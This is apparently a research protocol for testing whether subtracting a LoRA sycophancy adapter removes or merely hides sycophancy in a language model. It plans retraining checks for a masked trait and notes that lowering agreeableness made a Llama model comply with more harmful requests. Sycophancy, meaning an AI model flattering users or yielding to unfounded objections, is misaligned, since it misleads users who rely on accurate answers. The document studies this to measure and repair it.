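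1. From one original model, train a sycophancy adapter and a control adapter. The control uses the same prompts with honest replies of similar length and tone. Include justified updates in both sets of data, and keep one form of sycophancy, such as giving in to "Are you sure?", out of the sycophancy adapter's data so that it can serve as a new kind of prompt. Then train a separate copy of the original model to be sycophantic, using different conversations and different random starting values. This copy is the model to repair, and it should learn every form of sycophancy in the test.

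2. Apply the sycophancy adapter to both the original model and the sycophantic copy, at coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. Multiply only one of the two LoRA factors. At each coefficient, measure the log-odds of the sycophantic answer on fixed pairs, in both orders, because models can favor a position regardless of content. (Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias toward option A in Kelkar and colleagues' test.) Calculate the odd and even parts from these log-odds, and collect ordinary written answers as well. Repeat the sweep with at least three adapters from separate training runs.

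3. Test users who are wrong, users who are right, users who object without evidence and users who object with good evidence. Sort the answers into correct ones, sycophantic ones, refusals or evasions, and unjustified disagreement, and report all four shares. With 400 questions of each kind, a difference of about five points between two models will exceed two standard errors if the rates are near 15%. Several wordings of the same question should count as one observation. Choose the coefficient on a separate set of questions, and aim for the original model's level of sycophancy instead of zero.

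4. Measure control tasks at every coefficient, not only at the chosen one. These should cover knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, appropriate warmth and the handling of harmful requests, since reducing agreeableness made a Llama model comply with more of those. Compare the results with those of a carefully written system prompt on the unedited model.

5. Repeat the measurements with random vectors that have the same length as the adapter's weight change in every layer. One random vector, as in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, is not enough for sycophancy. On Qwen, the effects of Kelkar and colleagues' ten random vectors had a standard deviation of 0.83 in log-odds, so even their average was uncertain by about 0.26. Subtract the control adapter as well.

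6. Retrain the edited copy and the original model on a small set of new sycophantic conversations, with the same settings and several data orders. Measure both every few steps, on subjects that the retraining data do not cover. Include a copy repaired by preference training as a check on the test itself, since the blog result suggests that it should relearn quickly. Also retrain a copy of the original model that has had a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning, in case any extra training speeds up learning. If the edited copy gains log-odds faster than both models that never had the sycophantic training, subtraction has probably hidden the trait. If it keeps pace with them, while the copy repaired by preference training pulls ahead, removal is the more likely explanation.
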